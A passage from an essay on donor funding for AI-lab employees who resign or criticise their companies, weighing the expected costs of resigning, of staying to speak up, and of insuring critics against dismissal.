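Current rewards are probably too small to cause mass resignations at the labs. Suppose an engineer would lose $2 million by resigning, but would have a 2% chance of losing that amount if she stayed and criticised the company, which is an expected cost of $40,000. A $1.5 million grant for people who resign would cut the cost of resigning to $500,000, still more than twelve times the expected cost of staying and criticising. The grant would persuade her to resign only if she already thought that resigning would achieve far more, or if she could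 no longer bear to do the work.

The pull to leave is stronger for senior staff who have already sold enough shares to live on. They give up less by leaving, and donors are more likely to fund an institute for them. Losing them would also hurt a safety team the most. Former employees and others told Nolan that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew past 5,000 staff. Each such departure would make that harder. But safety researchers were already leaving OpenAI in large numbers in 2024, when there was much less money for dissenters, so people clearly leave for other reasons.

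Donors who don't want to encourage resignations could offer the same help to people whom a company dismisses for speaking up. In the engineer's case, a promise of $1.5 million after dismissal would cut the expected cost of staying and speaking from $40,000 to $10,000. At a 2% dismissal rate, the fund would expect to pay $30,000 for each employee it covered, so the $1.5 million it would pay one person who resigned could cover 50 critics who stayed. The fund would have to decide whether each dismissal was retaliation.
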